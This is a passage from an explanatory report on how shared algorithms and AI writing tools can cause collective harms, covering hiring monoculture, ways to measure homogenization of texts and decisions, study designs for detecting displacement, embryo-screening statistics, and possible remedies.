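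Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this result for choices that don't use up the option, such as which film to watch. Over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to collect the evidence that identifies the best option. Hiring forces some exploration because firms can't all hire the same favorite candidate. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate judgments did better than the ordinary shared algorithm.

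An ensemble again performed best overall. Over the 200 rounds, it chose better candidates than separate judgments did, and its records were about as useful for identifying the best candidates afterward. Many real platforms also reduce the problem by deliberately trying options that don't look best.

### How much can employers lose?

The two-firm trap shows that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse, but not how much worse. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the two-firm model.) The price of anarchy is the total value of the hires under the best possible arrangement, divided by the total when each firm acts in its own interest and none can gain by changing its method alone. This ratio is at most 2, however many firms and ranking methods there are. In the worked example above,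 it is about 1.01.

The proof compares the people firms hire in the best arrangement with those they hire when each firm looks after itself. In the self-interested outcome, some of the people from the best arrangement would already have been hired by other firms before their original employer's turn came. If these people account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, hiring them gives the self-interested outcome at least half the best value. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from people who would still be available. Firms could then get that much value in total, on average, by each switching alone to the method it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, together they must already be getting at least as much.

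A ratio close to 2 is possible, but only in an unusual case. In one example, n firms hire from a huge pool with only two good applicants, one slightly better than the other. One shared ranking always puts the better one first and everyone else in random order. Another always puts both somewhere in the top n. If all the firms used the second ranking, they would hire both good applicants. If they all use the first, they almost certainly hire only one, yet no firm can do better by switching alone.

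The limit assumes that each firm hires one person, that firms choose in random order, and that they all agree on what an applicant is worth. It also assumes that different ranking methods make independent errors and that firms can choose freely among them, so it wouldn't cover a market in which everyone had to use the same one. Finally, it assumes that no hire has negative value. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan had shown that if bad hires cost more than they bring in, a shared algorithm can turn a total gain into a total loss.

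Most importantly, rankings must be more often right than wrong: for any two applicants, with everyone else's place held fixed, the correct order must be at least as likely as the reverse. Prejudice can break this condition. If the correct order is only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to

1 + 1/(1 − δ)².

At δ = 0.2 it is about 2.6, and at δ = 0.5 it is 5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

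Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer reassuring. It does rule out the worst losses employers might fear when rankings are reasonable, though a ratio of 2 would still mean losing half the possible value. The calculation measures only how good the hires are, so it doesn't show which applicants missed out or why.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts, which researchers could study if vendors or regulators gave them the data. Nobody in these disputes has measured how much employers' mistakes overlap when they use different vendors, so it's unclear how much variety a shared algorithm would remove. The pymetrics records don't show whether people with no recommendations found work elsewhere or would have done the jobs well. The number of jobs filled might not stay fixed, because searches can fail when many firms pursue the same few people.

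Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. In the earlier example of 100 applicants and ten employers, a study might find that the same ten people got the jobs whether recruiters read 50 people's applications or nearly everyone's. Creel would still say that a shared screen had denied half the applicants a chance. Hedden and Raghavan would see little or no benefit in the extra reading, because it didn't change who got a job.

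Hedden and Raghavan also disagree with some philosophers about what the runners-up deserve. John Broome holds that when people have unequal claims to something that can't be shared, each should get a chance in proportion to their claim, so a slightly weaker applicant should still have some chance of the job. Hedden and Raghavan suspect that fairness may require giving it to the strongest applicant. They argue that even on Broome's view, separate algorithms aren't automatically fairer. If two people deserved chances of 90% and 10%, a system that gave them 100% and 0% would be closer to the ideal than one that gave them 50% each.

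## How can sameness across a population be measured?

Researchers usually measure how alike texts are by turning each one into an embedding and calculating how close the embeddings are. For decisions such as hiring, they count the people who get the same outcome from every system and compare that count with the number expected by chance. Both methods can mislead. Similarity scores can rise simply because people are writing longer texts, and several employers may reject the same applicants only because their applications are hard to judge.

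### Three measures of variety

The similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point the same way. The most common measure of sameness is the average over all pairs of texts:

average similarity = sum of the cosines of all pairs ÷ number of pairs.

Two populations can have the same average similarity even when one is more varied. Suppose four pupils each write an essay about sailing or cooking, in a funny or a solemn style. Two essays have a similarity of 1 if they share both subject and style, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. In a "mixed" class, the four essays cover all four combinations. In a "paired" class, two pupils write funny essays about sailing and two write solemn essays about cooking. The mixed class is more varied, but both classes have an average similarity of 0.33. In the mixed class, four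 of the six pairs of essays score 0.5 and the other two score 0. In the paired class, two pairs score 1 and the other four score 0.

Effective rank estimates the number of independent ways in which the texts differ. It uses the directions along which the embeddings spread out, and the share p of the total variance that lies along each:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p).

The part in brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The mixed class varies equally in subject and style, so its effective rank is 2. In the paired class, subject and style always change together, so the effective rank is 1.

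Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure of biodiversity to estimate how many distinct items a collection contains. To calculate it, put the similarities between all n items in a square table and divide every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues (λ), which show how much each independent pattern of similarity contributes, add up to 1, and

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

The score for n items is n if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 for the mixed class, and 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 for the paired class.

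| | Average similarity | Effective rank | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed class | 0.33 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Paired class | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

Average similarity also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large collection split evenly among unrelated subjects, it is roughly 1 divided by the number of subjects. Going from 2 subjects to 4 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25, but going from 50 to 100 lowers it only from 0.02 to 0.01, while the Vendi score doubles in both cases.

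Effective rank and the Vendi score tend to rise with the number of items, so a fair comparison needs samples of the same size. Burtch therefore calculated effective rank from 50 randomly chosen programs per Kaggle competition.

The result also depends on what the researcher compares. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) studied vibe coding, which means having an AI write software from a description. It found that 73 websites were as varied as about 12 completely different designs, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 15. It used a version of the Vendi score, from the family in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), that can give rare designs less weight. Comparing only the top part of each page raised the figure to 16. Sorting the sites into types instead gave 6 or 8, depending on the formula.

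In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of kinds of item, how evenly the items were divided among them, and how much the kinds differed. No measure responded to only one of these changes, so it's impossible to tell from a falling score which kind of variety has shrunk. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score ranked the sets more accurately than average pairwise distance did, and a measure called graph entropy did best overall. Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance, though its performance varied considerably with the embedding model.

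### When do shared rejections exceed chance?

For decisions, the simplest measure is the share of people who get the same outcome from every system. That share is hard to interpret by itself, because less accurate systems will fail more of the same people by chance. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide it by the share expected if the systems failed people independently:

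homogenization ratio = share failed by every system ÷ product of the systems' failure rates.

A ratio of 1 matches chance, and a higher one means that the systems fail the same people more often than chance would predict.

Suppose three employers' systems each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject the same applicant in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of cases. If they share one algorithm, all three wrongly reject the same 20% of applicants, and the ratio of this rate to the rate under independence is 25.

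Now suppose the systems share nothing, but half the applicants are easy to judge and half are hard. Each system wrongly rejects 5% of the easy applicants and 35% of the hard ones, which is still 20% overall. The share wrongly rejected by all three is

½ × 0.05³ + ½ × 0.35³ = 2.15%.

The ratio is now 2.7. An analyst who treated all applicants as equally hard to judge would wrongly conclude from this that the systems had something in common. The comparison with chance in the pymetrics data has this problem.

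The ratio also grows with the number of systems. If five employers shared the algorithm instead of three, the ratio would be 625 instead of 25, even though the same 20% of applicants would be rejected by all of them. Ratios from markets with different numbers of employers are therefore not comparable.

To calculate the ratio, researchers must also follow the same person from one employer to another, which privacy rules may prevent. They can compare failure rates for whole groups instead, but this can hide much of the effect. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with census data, the ratios for racial groups were close to 1 while those for individuals were clearly higher.

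Adjusting for difficulty isn't straightforward either. Toups and colleagues, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), kept independence as their main baseline because what counts as hard depends on who is judging. An application might be hard for three algorithms only because all three were trained on the same poor data.

### The verdict depends on the analyst

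Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much these choices matter. Earlier studies had found that language models agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using a baseline in which

probability of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Letting d vary between questions removed most of the excess agreement, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

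However, the analyst has to estimate each question's difficulty from the same answers. A question that all the models get wrong because of a shared flaw simply looks hard, so shared behavior is hardest to detect when every available model has it. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models' agreement looked like chance. Agreement beyond chance reappeared as they added models from other companies. They saw the same pattern in models that predict people's incomes.

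Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the questions' difficulty explained the agreement among the 72 models. They reached a firmer conclusion about a collection of 451 mostly open models, which fell into clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than which subjects they were good at. This suggests some real monoculture.

A flexible enough baseline can provably explain any pattern of agreement. If three employers share an algorithm, an analyst could still assume that 20% of applicants are impossible to judge correctly and the other 80% impossible to get wrong. Under that assumption, three independent systems would produce exactly the same rejections, so the outcomes alone can't show whether the agreement comes from the shared algorithm or from how hard each applicant is to judge.

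Jo and colleagues advise analysts to decide from theory, not from the data, what the baseline should be allowed to explain. Analysts should also justify their choice of models and questions, check whether the result holds under several reasonable baselines, and investigate if it doesn't.

### Six million comments and a misleading score

Similarity scores for texts have a different weakness. Fengming Liu studied two political forums on Reddit, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, and found that comments by conservatives became more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Their average cosine similarity rose 0.0081 above its earlier trend, while comments by liberals changed much less. The result held up under several statistical methods, but all of them used the same similarity scores, so these checks did not test the scores themselves.

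Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reexamined the data on 6.06 million comments from 2019 to 2025. The similarity scores came from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare the meanings of sentences. Even random pairs of comments averaged a cosine similarity of 0.92, because nearly all of DeBERTa's embeddings point in roughly the same direction. The embeddings of longer comments lie closer to that direction.

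To test the effect of length alone, Liu and Shu shortened 20,000 comments that each had at least 150 words. The average cosine similarity was 0.904 when they kept the first 10 words and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. That difference is eight times the reported rise among conservatives, although the writers and topics were the same. With BGE, a model trained to compare sentences, the average also rose with length, from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, another such model, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

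The average length of comments by conservatives fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then leveled off. The similarity score fell as the comments got shorter, then leveled off too. A trend line based on the early years predicted a further fall, so the flat scores after 2022 looked like a rise in similarity.

Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test on a sample of 915,000 comments. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from either forum and any month. This removed any real change in what people were writing, but the placebo still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. A simulation that drew every comment from one fixed pool and varied only the length reproduced 78%. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of the three models.

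The same problem appeared in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Similarity on two technical sites jumped after ChatGPT's release, but even more in the placebo. In this case, the answers had become longer.

### A correction that can reverse the answer

When embeddings all point in a similar direction, a common remedy is to subtract the average embedding from each one and rescale the results to equal length. Liu and Shu applied this correction to the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which AI suggestions had made people's stories more alike. With uncorrected scores, that effect appeared with all three models. After the correction, the AI-assisted stories appeared *less* alike than the unaided ones.

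The problem is that the rescaling discards each story's distance from the overall average and keeps only its direction. Suppose two AI-assisted stories lie 1 unit from the average, on opposite sides of it, and two unaided stories lie 10 units from it, in directions 60 degrees apart. The AI-assisted stories are 2 units apart and the unaided ones are 10 units apart. Yet the AI-assisted pair has a cosine of −1, the lowest possible, while the unaided pair has a cosine of 0.5, so the closer pair scores as less similar.

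Burtch also subtracted the average from the embeddings and rescaled them before measuring the distance between Kaggle programs. Effective rank, which Burtch calculated without rescaling, also showed that the wording became less varied while the approaches did not. The rescaling therefore probably doesn't explain that finding, though changes in program length could still affect it.

Liu and Shu rated 10 of 31 studies of text similarity as being at medium or high risk of errors like these. Studies that compare different periods were more exposed, with 6 of 12 at risk. These ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgments, and a study at risk may still be right. They recommend the following checks:

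- Report how similar random pairs of texts are, and how much of the score comes from a single direction in the embeddings.
- Use embedding models trained to compare sentences, and repeat the analysis with several of them.
- Compare texts of similar length, or adjust for length in another way.
- Run a placebo that keeps the lengths and shuffles everything else.
- Avoid rescaling after subtracting the average if some groups are more typical than others. If corrected and uncorrected scores disagree, report both.
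- Separate a shared topic from a shared way of writing.
- Try different starting dates, and test how often the method finds an effect in artificial data that contain none.

The check on topics matters because people often discuss the same news. At the time of 30 major political events, comments from different discussions on the two forums became more alike for about two weeks, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. Almost all of the increase in similarity came from the shared topic. If a study only compared averages before and after ChatGPT's release, a few busy news years could look like an effect of AI.

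Using better measures, Liu and Shu found that conservatives' and liberals' comments grew more similar between 2019 and 2022, and that this trend stopped before ChatGPT was released.

### Wording and ideas need separate measures

Similar wording need not mean similar ideas, so a measure that compares vocabulary can miss or exaggerate convergence in ideas. Embeddings can capture meaning or style, depending on their training. When Su and colleagues used an embedding designed for style, the measures failed to detect differences in subject. Researchers should therefore test their measure on examples with known answers, as Burtch did with programs that combined different methods and variable names.

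A measure of how similar papers' topics are can also pick up similarities in boilerplate. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They represented each paper by how often it used each scientific term, then calculated the distance between pairs of papers, from 0 for identical usage to 1 for no shared terms. Topics in health and life sciences appeared to converge, especially after 2022, but much of the change came from standard passages about licenses, data sharing and authors' contributions. Removing 105 stock terms brought the trend close to flat.

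Computer science papers have become more alike in topic since 2015, but at a nearly constant rate, as researchers concentrated on subjects such as deep learning. In mathematics and physics, the average distance between papers hardly changed. However, two random papers share so few terms that this average is always close to 1, so it could miss some narrowing, as average similarity can in a very varied collection.

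### Tracing a common source

An arbitrary detail, such as the random seed 42, can sometimes show that people are drawing on the same source, without any need for embeddings. Burtch compared programs by the same person or in the same competition, and found that those with comments resembling AI writing were more likely to use 42. Going from the lowest to the highest possible score for AI-like comments was associated with a 12.5 percentage point rise in the likelihood of using 42. But 42 was popular before AI assistants, and two programs with the same seed can solve a problem in completely different ways.

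A sudden rise in the use of certain words can also show how many writers use AI. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had helped with at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) refined the method.

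Suppose AI helps with a share β of papers. If a word appears in a fraction p of unassisted papers and a fraction s of assisted ones, the fraction of all papers that contain it is

q = (1 − β)p + βs.

Researchers can observe q and estimate p from the trend before ChatGPT, but they can't observe s. Since s can't be more than 1, however,

β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p).

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. If that trend still describes unassisted writing, AI must have helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of abstracts. A single word gives a low estimate because many assisted abstracts don't contain it, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted abstracts that contained any of a large set of such words. This raised the estimate to 68% for abstracts, and the estimate for full papers was 89%.

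A paper counts toward the 89% even if AI edited only a small part of it. For random 255-word passages, the estimates were 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

The method requires an estimate of how people would have written without AI, which becomes harder to make over time. Some people adopt the models' vocabulary even in speech, as *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports, while others avoid words associated with AI. Word lists also go out of date quickly, as the rise and fall of "delve" showed. Kosch and colleagues warn that these lists also reflect changes in topic and fashion.

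Widespread use of AI doesn't necessarily make everything alike. By the end of 2025, most biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance, but Bekkerman and colleagues found little narrowing of topics once they removed the stock terms. Of the 14,484 common words they tested across all five fields, 1,066 changed in frequency in a way that suggested AI's influence.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | Can show | Cannot show |
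| --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity | Whether typical pairs of texts have moved closer | How many distinct kinds of text there are |
| Effective rank | How many independent ways the texts differ | Whether all the texts have moved closer by the same proportion |
| Vendi score | Roughly how many distinct items there are | Whether items share words or ideas, unless the similarity score separates them |
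| Homogenization ratio | Whether systems fail the same people more often than the baseline predicts | Whether the cause is a shared component or difficult cases |
| Marker words and values | That many people probably drew on a common source | Whether their ideas or methods have converged |

None of these measures shows whether anyone is worse off. If a spelling checker corrects everyone's mistakes, people's texts become more alike and nobody loses anything. Harm can also occur without any increase in sameness, as when parents compete to have taller children and every child ends up taller by the same amount.

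## How can a study show that the shared tool caused a collective harm?

A study can show a collective harm by comparing whole groups, such as towns or schools, in which different shares of people use the tool. An ordinary trial compares users with non-users who live or compete alongside one another. If one person's use also changes the non-users' results, the difference between users and non-users doesn't give the total effect.

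### Why comparing users with non-users can mislead

An ordinary trial can go badly wrong, as the invented numbers for height show. Suppose that, in proportion to the share of families that select, the gain of 3 from having a taller child shrinks and the loss of 3 from having a shorter one grows. Selecting still subtracts 1.

| Uptake | Families that select | Families that don't | Difference | Average of all families |
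| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.25 | −0.75 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.50 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 75% | −0.25 | −2.25 | 2 | −0.75 |

At every level of uptake, a trial would show that selecting makes a family better off by 2. That is true for any one family, but the average family gets steadily worse off as more of them select. The trial would miss this decline because it uses non-users as the baseline, and their losses are part of the harm.

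Statisticians call this problem interference. It can also make an effect look too small. If people who never use AI pick up its vocabulary from people who do, a trial of a writing assistant might find that the texts in both groups are equally varied, even though both groups had lost variety.

Interference is common in online marketplaces. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) points out that items in a ranked list compete for the same shoppers, so a discount on some items changes the sales of the others. A company could randomize shoppers instead, but different shoppers would then see different prices, which European law tightly regulates. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) shows when a company can remove the main part of the bias by randomizing the scarcer side of the market. Where applicants outnumber jobs, the scarcer side is the employers, and those without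 the tool still have plenty of applicants to choose from. Such a trial might show whether a ranking algorithm helps employers fill jobs. Researchers would also have to vary the proportion of employers using the algorithm to learn what happens to applicants when most employers use it.

### A trial that varied the share of users

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) varied the share of job seekers who were offered job-search coaching in France. Coaching gives some applicants an edge over others, though it is not a selection tool. The government was paying private agencies to coach graduates under 30 who had gone at least six months without steady work. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering coaching to 0%, 25%, 50%,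 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then drew lots to decide who got the offers.

Eight months later, among people who were out of work at the start, those offered coaching were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But the people not offered coaching were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas with no coaching. Compared with people in those areas, an offer raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

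Fewer than half of the people offered coaching took it up, so the effect on those who did was larger. Compared with uncoached people in the same areas, every 1,000 people coached seemed to gain 57 extra long-term jobs. Compared with people in untouched areas, they gained 36. The coached areas also had about 2,300 uncoached people for every 1,000 coached, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them comes to 48 jobs. The net result is a loss of 12 jobs, although Crépon and colleagues caution that the true figure could easily be zero. Coaching cost €585 more per person than the ordinary service. If displacement is ignored, €100,000 would seem to buy about ten jobs, and even those gains had disappeared within a year.

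The displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, reports a loss of 7.7 points among people without an offer in the most competitive job markets.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than it may appear from these figures. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level. It came from men, with no clear loss among women, a difference the economists had not expected and could not fully explain. They also could not show that the loss grew as more people were offered coaching. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so offering coaching to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by 9.5 points. At the take-up rate they saw, the share who got coaching would have risen by about 4 points.

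Displacement doesn't always occur, either. Crépon and colleagues cite two studies that found little sign of it, one of a British program for unemployed young people and one of an online job marketplace. They also cite a Danish trial that did find signs of it.

Researchers could use the same design for a writing assistant, giving it to none of the pupils in some schools and to a quarter, half or all of them in others. They could then compare the variety and quality of all the essays in each school. The schools would have to be fairly isolated from one another. Crépon and colleagues could treat French job markets as separate because only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. But pupils in a school without the assistant could open one on their phones, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

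### When one country gets the tool later

Companies often release a feature in some countries before others, which can give researchers a comparison without an experiment. In 2023, the petition website Change.org added an assistant that drafts a full petition from a short description of the cause. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had access from October 2, but Australians did not get it until late December.

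*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) measured how petitions changed in the first three countries and subtracted the change in Australia over the same eleven weeks. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the spread of ChatGPT. The effect of an event that occurred only in Australia would remain in the estimate. The method assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the assistant, as they had before its release.

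The researchers estimated that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had the assistant. The average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, or 23%, from a starting level of 0.240. The median petition also became 49% longer, which may account for part of the rise in similarity.

This study also measured whether the writers got what they wanted, which most studies of similarity don't do. Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the assistant nearly one standard deviation higher on both writing quality and persuasiveness, but the petitions attracted no more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), so it may not have changed.

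Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote a second petition at least six months after their first. Among those who gained access to the assistant in between, the share whose petition got a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The assistant may not have caused this drop, because second petitions did worse in general. The odds of a comment fell by 25% for people who gained access, by 34% for people who had access both times, and by 18% for people who never had it, though the last drop was not statistically significant. Some first petitions succeed by luck, and their writers will tend to do worse the next time with or without AI.

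Even if the assistant reduced support, this need not be a collective harm. Corpus and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lack local knowledge, that readers may distrust them, or that writers may feel less attached to them and share them with fewer friends. Each of these could happen even if only one person used the assistant. A collective harm would require one writer's use to hurt another's petition, for example because good writing no longer stands out once everyone has it. Well-written petitions tended to do better before the assistant arrived, and this link weakened or reversed afterward, which hints at such an effect. Change.org could test for it by offering the assistant to a quarter of writers in some cities and three-quarters in others.

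### When everyone gets the tool at once

If a tool reaches everyone on the same day, researchers can only compare the present with the past. In an interrupted time series, they fit a trend to the period before the release and check whether the data depart from it afterward. A simple version is

y = a + bt + cA + dA(t − t₀),

where t is time, t₀ is the release date, and A is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The old trend has slope b, c is any sudden jump at the release, and d is any change in slope.

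The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which was not true for the Reddit comments. Researchers can also mistake the effect of another event around the release date for an effect of the tool. When people adopt a tool gradually, there may be no clear break in the trend.

Forecasts also quickly become imprecise. Corpus and colleagues used a more elaborate forecast to test whether the assistant changed the number of people writing petitions, because Australia's numbers had followed a different trend from the other countries'. They counted 354 fewer writers than forecast, but the 95% range ran from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more.

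A time series can't separate the harm users do to themselves from the harm they do to others, because everyone's situation changes together. Evidence is more convincing if the outcome changed most in the places where uptake rose fastest.

### How many children would it take?

With embryos, the main obstacles are numbers and time. One child's risk of bipolar disorder doesn't depend on how many other parents used a score, so comparing selected with unselected children would give the right answer if there were enough of them. In the earlier example, choosing the best of ten embryos for schooling raised the risk from 1.0% to 1.16%. The number of children needed in each group is

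n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Risk among selected children, if it is 1.0% among others | Children needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 1.08% | About 250,000 |
| 1.16% | About 65,000 |
| 2% | About 2,300 |
| 4% | About 420 |

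With 65,000 children in each group, researchers would expect about 754 cases among the selected children and 650 among the others. The first row applies if only half of the "selected" children came from embryos ranked for schooling, which would halve the difference and roughly quadruple the number of children needed.

No family or clinic could notice such a rise. A clinic with 1,000 selected children would expect 11.6 cases instead of 10, and chance commonly moves such a count up or down by about three. If 1% of America's 100,000 IVF babies a year came from embryos selected for schooling, it would take 65 years to reach 65,000 such children, and researchers would then have to wait for the youngest to grow up. If all IVF babies were selected this way, eight months of births would be enough, but researchers would still have to wait just as long for the children to grow up.

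The comparison children would also have to come from similar families. Couples who pay for scores are probably richer than other IVF patients, and their children may differ for that reason alone.

Medical bodies have asked for studies that follow screened children, but results are a long way off. In *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection*, a 2024 statement by American medical geneticists, Grebe, Khushf and colleagues noted that nobody had published short-term or long-term outcomes. ASRM adds that it will take decades before anyone can properly judge how well the scores predict adult diseases.

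### Faster ways to look for side effects

The quickest substitute is to study adults who already have high or low scores, especially those with extreme scores, because their risks differ more. *Polygenic scores in psychiatric research and clinical practice* puts the lifetime risk of schizophrenia at 4 to 6% for people in the top 1% of schizophrenia scores, compared with 1% in the population. A few hundred people in each group would be enough to detect a difference that large.

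A score's side effects are weaker than its effect on its own target, but a large enough dataset can reveal them. *Splitting schizophrenia* examined 381,688 people in the UK Biobank and found that each standard deviation increase in bipolar score was associated with 0.14 more years of education. Schizophrenia scores had no detectable link with education.

However, the people who volunteer for such studies are not typical. The UK Biobank members who also filled in a mental health questionnaire averaged 15.7 years of education, compared with 14.0 for the larger group. If people with severe illness are less likely to respond, a study based on the questionnaire could miss many cases. Studies of today's adults also do not settle the earlier doubts about whether the same links hold among siblings and in later environments. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* raises these doubts too.

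Comparing adult siblings addresses the first of those doubts. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 74 Chinese women who had breast cancer with 110 unaffected sisters. The study's best score had an accuracy of 0.60, meaning it would rank a random affected woman above a random unaffected one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Women in the top 10% of scores had about four times the odds of cancer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 6.3, even though breast cancer is common and was the score's target.

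A sibling study of schooling scores and bipolar disorder would have to be far larger. The higher-scoring sibling in a pair scores 0.8 standard deviations above the other on average. On the same assumptions as before, their risks would be about 1.06% and 0.95%, and researchers would need roughly 130,000 pairs to detect the difference. They would need fewer if they used the exact scores instead of only which sibling scored higher. The study would still be huge, but it could use siblings who are already adults.

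Only a registry of screened births could show what happens to the selected children. For each birth, it would have to record which scores the parents used, how the chosen embryo compared with the others, and the child's later health. No registry appears to follow children born after polygenic screening, though companies may keep private records. The nearest example is Germany's national registry, which records every request for genetic testing of embryos, whether or not an ethics commission approves it (Haining, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024, *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*). But German rules do not seem to allow polygenic screening, so the registry is unlikely to include such births. In the United States, where companies sell polygenic screening, no federal agency is responsible for regulating embryo testing.

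A registry would be most useful for finding a large side effect that nobody had predicted. If selection doubled the risk of a disease that normally affects 1% of people, researchers could detect the increase by comparing about 2,300 selected children with 2,300 others. With 500 in each group, which is a generous guess at the number of selected children born so far, they could reliably detect only a rise to about 3.7% or more. If the disease appeared in childhood, they could find out within a few years.

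### Four questions to ask in order

1. **Is there a shared source?** Counting brands isn't enough, because different brands can share data. If users have no source in common, their similar results probably have some other cause.
2. **Do outcomes move together beyond the baseline?** The baseline should allow for things like text length, shared topics and applicants who are hard to judge. If the answer is no, the tool probably hasn't reduced variety or spread an error. It could still have started a race.
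3. **Does the total get worse as uptake rises?** The total must include non-users. If it stays the same while users gain, the tool has only moved benefits from some people to others, as the French coaching may have done.
4. **Who bears the cost?** The harm is collective only if one person's choice makes other people worse off.

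## What reduces these harms, and what does it cost?

The remedy for a collective harm depends on its cause. Shippers will choose another carrier if they learn that one is full, but couples still have reason to select for height even when they know everyone else is doing it.

| Cause | Possible remedy | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowding | Current information, or different advice for different users | Somebody has to collect the information and share it |
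| A race | Fees, limits or agreements | They also stop people who would benefit for other reasons |
| Shared mistakes | Separate tools, separate data or drawing lots | More data, or passing over people with better scores |
| A shift in an untargeted trait | Adding the trait to the score | A smaller gain in the target |
| Loss of variety | Several assistants, or rewards for originality | Distraction, or somewhat less polished work |

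Cattle breeders restored fertility by adding it to their selection index. Parents can likewise select on several scores, but only for traits that somebody measures.

### Sharing information and varying the advice

In the simulated freight market, shippers' net benefit roughly doubled once their agents could see how much room each carrier had left, but the carriers' benefit fell from about 0.44 to 0.35 per unit of freight. The carriers have the information that would ease the crowding, but they would lose money by sharing it. A booking platform paid by shippers would have more reason to collect it.

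With the two immune variants, information arrives a generation late. A tool could instead give couples different advice. If everyone used it, and it recommended A to 10 out of every 19 couples, chosen at random, and B to the rest, the harm to each child would be about 4.74 instead of 9. No couple could do better by ignoring the advice. But the company would need to know how the harm from each variant changes as it becomes more common, and it can't learn that from today's patients.

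### Making a race less attractive

In the invented height example, a family gains 2 by selecting, whatever the others do. A fee of 2.5 would turn that gain into a loss of 0.5. Nobody would select, so nobody would pay the fee, and every family would end up at 0 instead of −1. A fee of 1 would leave families worse off than no fee, because they would all still select and pay the fee as well. A voluntary agreement would be fragile, because any family that broke it would gain 2.

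A ban works like a very high fee. Unless it has exceptions, it also stops parents who want to spare a child a serious growth disorder.

### Does a second assistant restore variety?

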